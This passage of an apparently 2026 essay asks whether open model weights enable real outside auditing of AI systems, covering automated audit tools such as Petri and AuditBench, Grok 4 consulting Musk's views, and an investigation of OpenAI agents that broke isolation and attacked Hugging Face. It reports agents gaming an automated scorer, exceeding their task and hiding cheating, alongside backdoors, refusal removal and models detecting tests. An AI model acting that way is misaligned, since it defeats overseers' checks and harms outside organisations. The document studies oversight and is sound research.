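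Outsiders with enough hardware to run K3 would still lack its training data. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its site, lists the size of that data and the way Moonshot collected and labelled it as undisclosed. Moonshot warns that K3 may show "excessive proactiveness", making unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and blames its emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training. Outsiders could use the API to measure how often this happens, but without the training data they could not check Moonshot's explanation as Xiao and Aranguri checked theirs for OLMo 2.

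### Who knows how to look

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Interpretability is only one part of the technical work. The estimate adds up the staff of known organisations, so it probably misses many university researchers who study how models behave without calling it safety. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be smaller than the number who signed up for OpenAI's gpt-oss contest.

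Some of the largest teams work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They have the chips to examine a model of K3's size and plenty of practice on their own models. But their employers compete with Moonshot, and the teams spend most of their time on models that outsiders cannot download. Smaller groups work at non-profits such as Redwood Research and EleutherAI, at companies such as Goodfire, in government institutes and at universities.

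University researchers are more independent but have much less computing power. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, who could typically use one to eight accelerators at a time, for days or weeks. Eight would be enough for K3 only if they were the newest kind. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic teams had become rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, and warned that influential models would get less outside scrutiny as a result. They also found that academics increasingly build on models that companies have trained and released, so open weights already make up for part of the gap.

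### What ordinary users want from open models

The many-eyes argument also depends on people who aren't professionals. Raymond's volunteers were people who used a program and wanted it to work. The closest equivalent for AI is r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. *Open AI in the Wild* drew on more than 52,000 posts from the forum between March 2023 and January 2025 and analysed 134 of the most discussed in detail.

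Members chose open models mainly for control, privacy, cheap experiments and freedom from restrictions. Some complained that companies had changed a model behind an API without notice and broken their work. One built a therapy tool and did not want patients' words to leave the machine. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Many wanted models with refusals removed, and one compared a model with safety limits to "a dull knife that can't cut".

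The study does not report checking a developer's alignment claims as one of forum members' motives. This is weak evidence that no members care about it, since the researchers did not ask them directly and selected posts about adopting and adapting models. But members do check other claims. When someone posted impressive test scores, experienced members asked whether the tasks had been cherry-picked and reported where the model had failed for them. Members also pooled their results to see how much quality models lose when compressed to run on home computers.

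They could also organise larger projects. When one member published a promising fine-tuned model but could not afford to make bigger versions, others donated computing power and trained three, the largest with 30 billion weights. This community has the enthusiasm Raymond described, and directs it at whether a model is good enough to use. Members will report a model that writes bad code, but they may never notice one that subtly favours some politician, and they lose nothing by missing it.

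The forum's members also move on to new models quickly. The study cites Madiha Zahrah Choksi and colleagues, who found that users of open models switch to each new one as it overtakes the last. OpenBSD's developers had years to find old flaws because the code stayed in use. CrowdStrike published its findings on DeepSeek-R1 ten months after the model's release, when many of its users had probably switched.

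### Where the downloads go

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads. Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk found in *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) that 1 per cent of models had 99 per cent of downloads and over 70 per cent had none. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because a server that fetches the same file every night adds to the count each time. Many of the most downloaded models are small ones that compare or sort texts, and few people worry that these have hidden aims.

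Concentration should make checking easier. If two experts spent three months on each of the 200 most popular models, the work would take 100 person-years, which is a lot but not impossible, since it is about a sixth of what McAleese's 600 people can do in a year. But the UK institute's blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged most of them, so even three months per model might not be enough to find a well-hidden aim. The experts would also have to check the fine-tuned copies.

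### Does openness leave power where it was?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a broader criticism in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They argue that people have carried over the meaning of "open" from software to AI, where it fits badly, because a program mostly needs its code and a computer, while an AI system needs several things that only a few companies have in quantity.

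Widder and his co-authors note that data is often secret, and expensive to collect and clean even when it isn't. Models also depend on large numbers of people, many of them badly paid, to label examples and rate answers. Computing power depends on scarce chips, most of them from one supplier. Even the free software that most researchers use to build models came largely from big companies. Meta started PyTorch and Google started TensorFlow, and each gains when outsiders write code that fits its systems. A company that releases weights gives away none of these resources. They conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that companies can use talk of openness to win lighter regulation.

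K3 fits much of this description. Its data is undisclosed, and few organisations could build a rival from its weights. James Howison, who co-wrote the forum study, has argued that people cooperate well on open-source software when it is cheap to copy and run. Linux ran on an ordinary personal computer, but a copy of K3 is of little use to anyone who can't afford to run it.

The argument is weaker as an objection to public checking. Widder and his co-authors concede that the most open systems allow some forms of oversight and experimentation. Checking a model also costs far less than building one, so someone who could never compete with Moonshot might still rent eight accelerators for a week and expose a fault. But companies decide which models exist to be checked and whether to release the next version's weights. Meta's reversals on Muse Spark show how quickly such decisions can change.

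### What researchers have done with open weights

A large body of research that would not exist without open weights counts against the critique. The UK institute built its sandbagging models from Meta's Llama, and Lamerton and Roger built their loyal models from Alibaba's Qwen. The August study of research papers cited in the NDTV column suggests that researchers now use open models routinely.

Small open models are useful partly because some findings carry over to larger ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to search for strings of odd characters that would make a model answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models. They succeeded about half the time on GPT-4, but only about 2 per cent of the time on Claude 2. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction represents refusal in each of 13 open chat models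 with up to 72 billion weights. Two years later Anthropic used the same idea to remove most refusals from GLM-5.3, a far more capable model.

Some results from small models don't hold for large ones. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training best in the largest models, so a researcher who tested only small ones would have overestimated how well the training removes them. Both successes above concern refusals, which are frequent and easy to recognise. Nobody has shown that a method for finding hidden aims in a model with 8 billion weights works on one with 2.8 trillion.

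Published tools let more people study a model's internals. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. A student can use it to look up which features are active in a Gemma model without training anything. Making the autoencoders took about 15 per cent as much computing as training the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, and used about 20 petabytes of recorded internal states. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion weights, and took about 110 petabytes of storage.

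These tools also partly support the argument made by Widder and his co-authors, since it took a company of Google's size to make them, and Google chose which models to cover. K3 has about 100 times as many weights as the largest Gemma 3. Unless Moonshot or another rich organisation pays for a similar set, outsiders who want to study K3 this way will have to build the tools themselves.

### Why nobody may look

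Even people with the money and skill to check a model have a reason to leave it to others, because an audit of K3 would benefit everyone who uses it, but whoever carried it out would bear the whole cost. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Raymond's formula does not account for it, because N is the number of people who search, not the number who could.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann worked out a simple version, the volunteer's dilemma, in 1985. Suppose that N companies use a model and that an audit by any one of them would protect them all. The audit is worth b to each company and costs c to the one that does it. Let q be the chance that any given company doesn't audit. A company that audits gains b − c for certain, while one that doesn't audit gains b only if at least one other company does, which has probability 1 − q^(N−1). The pattern is stable when both choices are equally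 good, so q^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody audits is then q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the audit costs $20,000 and is worth $100,000 to each company, so c/b is 0.2. With two companies, the chance that nobody audits is 4 per cent. With ten it is about 17 per cent, and with a thousand it is almost 20 per cent, even though the audit is then worth $100 million to them in total. In this model, adding potential reviewers makes it more likely that a fault goes unexamined, because each company can reasonably expect that another has looked.

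Unlike Diekmann's identical companies, real auditors have different motives. Some enjoy the work, and others want to publish, win a prize or embarrass a rival. These rewards are why CrowdStrike and Anthropic published studies of Chinese models, and why people entered OpenAI's contest. But the rewards go mostly to people who find something. An academic who spent $14,600 on a week with K3 and found nothing wrong would struggle to publish the result, and the next researcher wouldn't know anyone had tried. The dilemma also disappears if everyone knows whose job the audit is, which is an argument for paying someone to do it.

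### Shared machines and public money

Governments have mostly tried to solve the hardware problem. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on public and donated computers. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips for researchers. In theory, a machine of that size could run hundreds of copies of K3, but the researchers who apply to use it work in many fields, including medicine and climate.

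The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University in Boston is the project best suited to checking large models. David Bau, who also worked on the censorship in R1 1776, leads it, and it received $9 million from the National Science Foundation in 2024. The project keeps large open models running on shared hardware. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop, and the shared machine runs it inside the model and returns only the requested numbers. Because many people use the same copy, nobody has to rent a cluster for a few minutes of measurement. The project's largest early model was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, about a seventh of K3's size. At November's prices, $9 million would keep one copy of K3 running for almost 12 years if none of it went on staff.

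The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research and an offer of cloud computing from Amazon. In August, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to a project led by Ai2 to build fully open models for science. Slightly more than half of that is to come from Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in open models.

These programmes mostly support researchers who propose their own questions, or developers who build new models. None makes anyone responsible for examining a particular release such as K3. A researcher would have to choose that model, apply for machine time, adapt the tools and finish before attention moved to the next model.

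## AI systems as reviewers of open code and open models

In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that someone checks a model depends on what the check costs. In the earlier example of a thousand companies, software that cut the price of an audit from $20,000 to $200 would reduce the chance that nobody pays for one from almost 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. AI systems have already made checking open-source code cheaper, and they have found flaws that people missed for decades. There is much less evidence that they can find a hidden aim in a model, and the strongest systems belong to companies whose own models need checking.

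### Old bugs in OpenSSL and Firefox

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, ran its system on OpenSSL in August 2025 and reports that it found three flaws in eight days. On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project published fixes for twelve more. In a post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, AISLE claims to have discovered all twelve. Some dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*, so they had survived the extra staff, the audit and the fuzzing that followed Heartbleed. HackingPassion, a security blog, lists one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low.

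Much of this comes from a company advertising its product, but the OpenSSL developers' own records support at least part of it. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and a third person from another company with finding the moderate flaw. In April 2026 the project fixed seven more flaws. AISLE says it found five of them, bringing its total to 20 in about six months. Stanislav Fort of AISLE writes that OpenSSL accepted the company's own fixes for half of the flaws it found.

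Anthropic has reported similar results with its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which by February 2026 had found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher confirmed each one. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. The stronger Mythos Preview then found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD, whose developers had audited their code unusually thoroughly.

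### More reports than maintainers can repair

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 invited organisations so that they can find and fix flaws. Six independent security firms checked 1,752 of the model's findings in open-source projects and confirmed 90.6 per cent as real flaws and 62.4 per cent as high or critical in severity, according to daily.dev's *Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

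Repair has been much slower. Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects by 22 May 2026, and Anthropic knew that 97 of them (6 per cent) had been fixed. Some of the others may have been reported too recently, since an average fix takes about two weeks. But Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures because Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked the public to trust it.

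Maintainers also receive many worthless AI-generated reports. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why this matters by calculating the cost per real flaw. They add up the cost of finding suspected flaws, checking them, and preparing, reviewing and releasing repairs, then divide by the number of flaws that turn out to be real.

Suppose an AI program reports 1,000 suspected flaws at $1 each, and a person spends $100 worth of time checking each one. If a tenth are real, each real flaw costs $1,010 before repair, and making the AI free would save only $10 of that. If nine in ten are real, as in the Glasswing sample, the cost falls to about $112. Greater accuracy therefore saves maintainers far more than cheaper searching. AI can now supply the attention that OpenSSL lacked in 2012, but someone still has to pay people to check and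 fix the flaws it reports.

### How an automated audit of a model works

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to make auditing a model's behaviour similarly easy. One language model, the auditor, tests another, the target, through simulated conversations, and a third, the judge, scores the results (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025).

A researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as that a model will resist having its goals changed, and writes a short scenario for the auditor, called a seed instruction. In one of Anthropic's examples, the target model acts as a financial adviser and can read a file saying that an update tomorrow will make it push every client towards risky investments, because these earn higher fees. The auditor plays a partner in the firm, invents the client files and asks for recommendations. If the target's answers reveal nothing, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try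 a different approach.

The judge then extracts the relevant passages from the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 36 qualities, including deception of the user and self-preservation. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the scenario. Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building one experiment by hand and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes.

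People still do most of the choosing of what to look for. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying one that a person had supplied. Petri comes with a library of scenarios, which had grown to 181 by January 2026, but a model's hidden aim would probably go unnoticed if none of them related to it.

Petri is a black-box tool, so it can test closed models as well as open ones. Open weights still help, because some companies' APIs hide part of the tested model's reasoning.

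### What AI investigators found in AuditBench

An AI investigator can start afresh every time, unlike the specialists in Anthropic's auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues used this ability to compare tools on AuditBench's 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models trained in different ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers only praise.

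The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens while questioning a target model, then listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model checked whether any guess was right. At the price Pesoli and colleagues list for Haiku, those tokens cost about 13 cents, though reading the target's answers and running the target cost extra. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

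| What the investigator could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper that writes many openings for the target's answers (black-box) | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that has the target write the user's messages (black-box) | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that gives the target plain text to continue (black-box) | 58.0% |
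| Chat and a tool that pushes the target's internal state towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. These models had been trained on documents describing the behaviour and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against admitting it. On models with the stronger kind, white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from examples of the behaviour instead of descriptions, and the average success rate on them across all tools was 22.2 per cent. A developer who wanted to hide an aim could train a model the same way.

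The honesty tool did badly because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, with models that were sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this scepticism in one run out of 16 using chat alone, and in eight when it could also see which features were active. But with two of the black-box helpers, it discovered the scepticism in 15.

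These figures depend on the investigator's skill as well as the tools. Haiku could give the target plain text to continue, but when it had no helper for doing so, it ignored the option in two-thirds of runs. A more capable investigator might make better use of white-box tools too.

Running more copies is cheap, but it produces more wrong answers. If one run in 16 finds the behaviour, 50 independent runs have a 96 per cent chance of finding it at least once. They also produce 500 guesses, and only about three of the runs include a right one. On AuditBench, the researchers can pick out the right guesses because they planted the behaviour, but on a real model somebody would have to investigate all 500.

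### Why a hidden aim is harder to confirm than a bug

When Anthropic searched open-source code with Claude Opus 4.6, it focused on bugs that corrupt a program's memory. Anthropic says these are relatively easy to confirm because the program crashes or a standard checking tool detects the error. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic can run the same input and see the same crash. An AI reviewer can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as people can easily discard its mistakes.

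A transcript can show what a model did but not why. In some Petri scenarios, the model being tested worked inside a company and found evidence of wrongdoing, and some models tried to report the company to outsiders. They sometimes did this even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean and its files called this safe. Anthropic took this as evidence that the models were playing a part in what looked like a story, but a hidden aim or a plain misunderstanding could produce the same transcript.

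Software testers can identify a bug by a crash, but Petri relies on a model to judge the results, and judges disagree. When Anthropic used five models as judges, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Results also depend on the auditor, and *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that the same target can look fairly safe under one auditor and dangerous under another. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents a new scene for each run, which makes repeated runs hard to compare.

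The target may also detect the test and behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Petri's transcripts of coding work passed for real use only 4.6 per cent of the time. Giving the auditor genuine instructions, tools and code raised this to 32.8 per cent but did not significantly change how often the targets cheated, which suggests the artificial setting had not distorted that result much.

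Making tests more realistic can also hide the choice they are meant to test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports changes that roughly halved how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested, but some targets then missed the planted temptation because it was less conspicuous. A newer approach, in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), has the auditor continue a transcript of real use.

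Some faults in models can be confirmed almost as firmly as a software bug. For example, anyone can rerun CrowdStrike's kind of test on DeepSeek-R1 and count the insecure programs it writes. The closest equivalent for confirming the cause of a behaviour is a retraining test like the one Xiao and Aranguri ran on OLMo 2. AI reviewers will raise many more suspicions than people do, so full openness becomes more valuable because it lets outsiders check those suspicions with retraining tests.

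### Who controls the reviewers

Most people cannot use Mythos Preview, the strongest code reviewer described here, because Anthropic chooses who gets access. AI systems that review models are easier to obtain, but they tend to come from the same few companies. In Petri 2.0's published results, every auditor and judge was a closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), one Claude model was both auditor and judge.

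When Anthropic compared judges from rival companies, it found only slight evidence that they favour their own family of models. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, saying it wanted people to see the results as neutral. That changes who maintains the scenarios and the code, but anyone who runs Petri still has to choose models to act as auditor and judge. If those models are closed, their owners can change them or refuse to let them be used this way.

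Hugging Face ran into such a refusal in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first tried to work out what the intruder had done by sending a log of more than 17,000 events to leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

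The staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days and kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Its business depends on open models, so it had a reason to tell this story. But OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models and whose agents had caused the damage, confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

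Content filters can also obstruct model auditors, who have to send alarming material. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) dropped 32 of Petri's 181 scenarios, some because they set off content filters. An auditor who holds the reviewing model's weights doesn't need the provider's permission and can keep using the same version for as long as the work takes.

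Hugging Face's success in reconstructing an attack is weaker evidence that open models can find hidden aims. That task is more like finding bugs, because investigators can check each step against the machines' records. AuditBench could test directly whether open models can find hidden aims, since its models and investigator are public and anyone could replace Haiku with GLM-5.2. In Petri's first trials, two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2, often failed to call their tools in the right format. Open models have improved a great deal since then, but an auditor has to handle more tools than a target does.

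Using an open reviewer also means trusting whoever trained it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model only after American ones failed. A reviewer from Z.ai might judge Chinese models too leniently, as GPT-5 seemed to do with OpenAI's. People who have its weights can at least test it on models with known faults and compare its verdicts with those of a rival's reviewer. Agreement between reviewers from Z.ai and Anthropic would be stronger evidence than either verdict alone, but weaker than it seems if one was trained on the other's output, because both might then miss the same faults.

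## Grok 4 and the Hugging Face attack: what outsiders learned without weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can work without the developer's permission, but outsiders have also exposed faults in models without having the weights. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. A year later, three researchers read the records of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The weights alone would probably not have revealed the faults in either case.

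### How users caught Grok 4 consulting Musk

xAI released Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting the behaviour first. When he asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave referred to Musk's views.

The programmer Simon Willison heard about it from Howard, paid $22.50 for an account and saw the same thing on his first attempt. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) says he asked whom Grok supported in the conflict and demanded a one-word answer. xAI let users open a log of the model's reasoning and searches, which showed Grok searching the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, with a note that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

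The search was stronger evidence than the note because the search log recorded an action the software took, whereas a model's written reasoning can leave out what shaped its answer.

TechCrunch got similar results on immigration and other contested topics. By contrast, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok did not bring up Musk when asked for the best type of mango. The behaviour also varied. In one user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of both sides' arguments.

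Many eyes worked here much as Raymond described. Each person tried a slightly different question, and together they found that Grok looked up Musk's opinions mainly when someone asked for its own opinion on a contested subject. They found this in two days, but the fault was easy to see. A model trained to share Musk's opinions could give them without looking them up, and its log would show nothing odd.

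### What xAI's prompts and older weights could settle

Companies usually give a chatbot a system prompt, which is a set of instructions it receives before each conversation. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit to the prompt made the chatbot raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nobody could have found that edit by examining the weights, because the system prompt is not stored in them.

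Grok 4 would also recite its system prompt when asked. Willison found no mention of Musk in the prompt, which instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, so Grok was not following its instructions. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looked up Musk's views when asked for its own. Anyone able to write the system prompt could test this by telling the model that another company had built it, then seeing whose views it looked up.

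On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to the prompt that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". It posted the change on GitHub, so users could read the new wording and repeat their questions, but they could not confirm that the service used exactly the published text. The edit did not change the weights, so the habit might return in a product that used Grok 4 with a different prompt.

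xAI disclosed another fault at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web, where it found a viral joke about an earlier episode in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The fault needed the model, the search tool and that week's internet, so someone testing the weights offline would have missed it.

In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, without the training data. Outsiders could now examine that model's internals, but they could learn little from it about why Grok 4 had consulted Musk, because Grok 4 had different training, a different prompt and different search tools.

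### What three outsiders learned at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the public could not read their reasoning as it could read Grok's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

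OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

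These records helped to explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to the test. Through an oversight by the test's makers, many agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, these agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an effort to make their cheating look legitimate.

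Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even while they tried to fool the scorer. An investigator with only the stolen data and the damage at Hugging Face could not have drawn that distinction.

The investigators had access to the transcripts but too little time to read them all. Many ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, one person reading eight hours every day would need about 45 years to finish. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was itself behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They caught it making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

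They checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could not reveal activity missing from both.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about a period that it defined. This scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version of the report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, no redaction removed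 anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, commenters on the report called the inquiry too small and too narrow. One argued that it was not independent, because METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the first records proved insufficient, and that the result was much better than OpenAI's account alone. Both points seem right. The report is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but very little evidence about how well OpenAI was supervising them.

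### Why the weights would not have shown it

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Even if OpenAI had published the weights, someone running one copy on ordinary requests would probably have seen nothing like the attack. The agents acted as they did because they had impossible tasks, a channel between hundreds of copies, and no one to stop them. A tester would have had to think of recreating these conditions, which outsiders learned about only from the records.

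The public could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5 per cent. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests. The investigators think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The same weights can therefore be fairly safe in a public product but dangerous in an experiment without those filters.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, and it wants the access it recommends, but its argument also holds against open weights, since developers normally publish weights only after training ends.

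The transcripts record what the agents did in one set of circumstances. With the main model's weights, the investigators could have rerun the test with solvable tasks, or without the message channel, to see which condition mattered. They could not query the model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either.

### What a weights file leaves out

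Between them, the two cases and DeepSeek's filtered app show how much of a working AI system lies outside its weights.

| Missing from the weights | Example | How outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The line xAI added to stop Grok 4 deferring to Musk | Read the published version, or ask the model to recite it |
| Tools | Grok's searches of X and the web | A visible log of what the model did |
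| Filters | The blocks on hacking requests that OpenAI switched off | Compare the service with the same weights run without filters |
| Logs | The messages between OpenAI's agents | Only if the developer hands them over |
| Internal versions | The research model behind most of the attack | Only with access inside the company |
| Proof of identity | Whether a service runs the weights its developer published | Compare its answers with those of a downloaded copy |

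People who use a model through somebody else's service see only its answers, so they can't check the developer's signature as they could if they ran their own copy. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published a statistical test for this situation. They sent the same prompts many times to a service and to a reference copy of the weights, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

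A host may have compressed the model to save money, so a difference does not prove bad faith. But an audit of the published Llama might not apply to the model those customers were using. The test also requires the weights, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it to check whether ChatGPT runs the model that OpenAI's safety documents describe. Even with an open-weight model, claimants at a benefits office could not run the test unless the office let them query its system.

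### The strongest models are closed

Public inspection of weights also tends to lag behind the most capable models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its estimate of about three months in October 2025. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model.

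The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four. The post also notes that private testers may have used hosts that serve degraded versions of open models, as some hosts in Gao's study did. That would exaggerate the gap.

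Audits add to the delay. If a model is four months behind the closed frontier at release and outsiders take ten months to find a fault, as they did with DeepSeek-R1, the model is 14 months behind by the time they find it. Epoch's figure also compares only released models, and the companies have stronger ones in development. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal.

A four-month lag matters less for many faults than for dangerous capabilities. Millions of people use older models, and a political bias in those models still harms them. Some findings about open models also carry over to closed ones, as Ye's forged reasoning did in the gpt-oss contest. But if a serious hidden aim first appears in the most capable models, people who can study only open weights will not be the first to see it.

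### Examiners inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders another form of access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same with "employee-like access". Apollo gives three reasons such access is necessary. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

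Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of a model's design.

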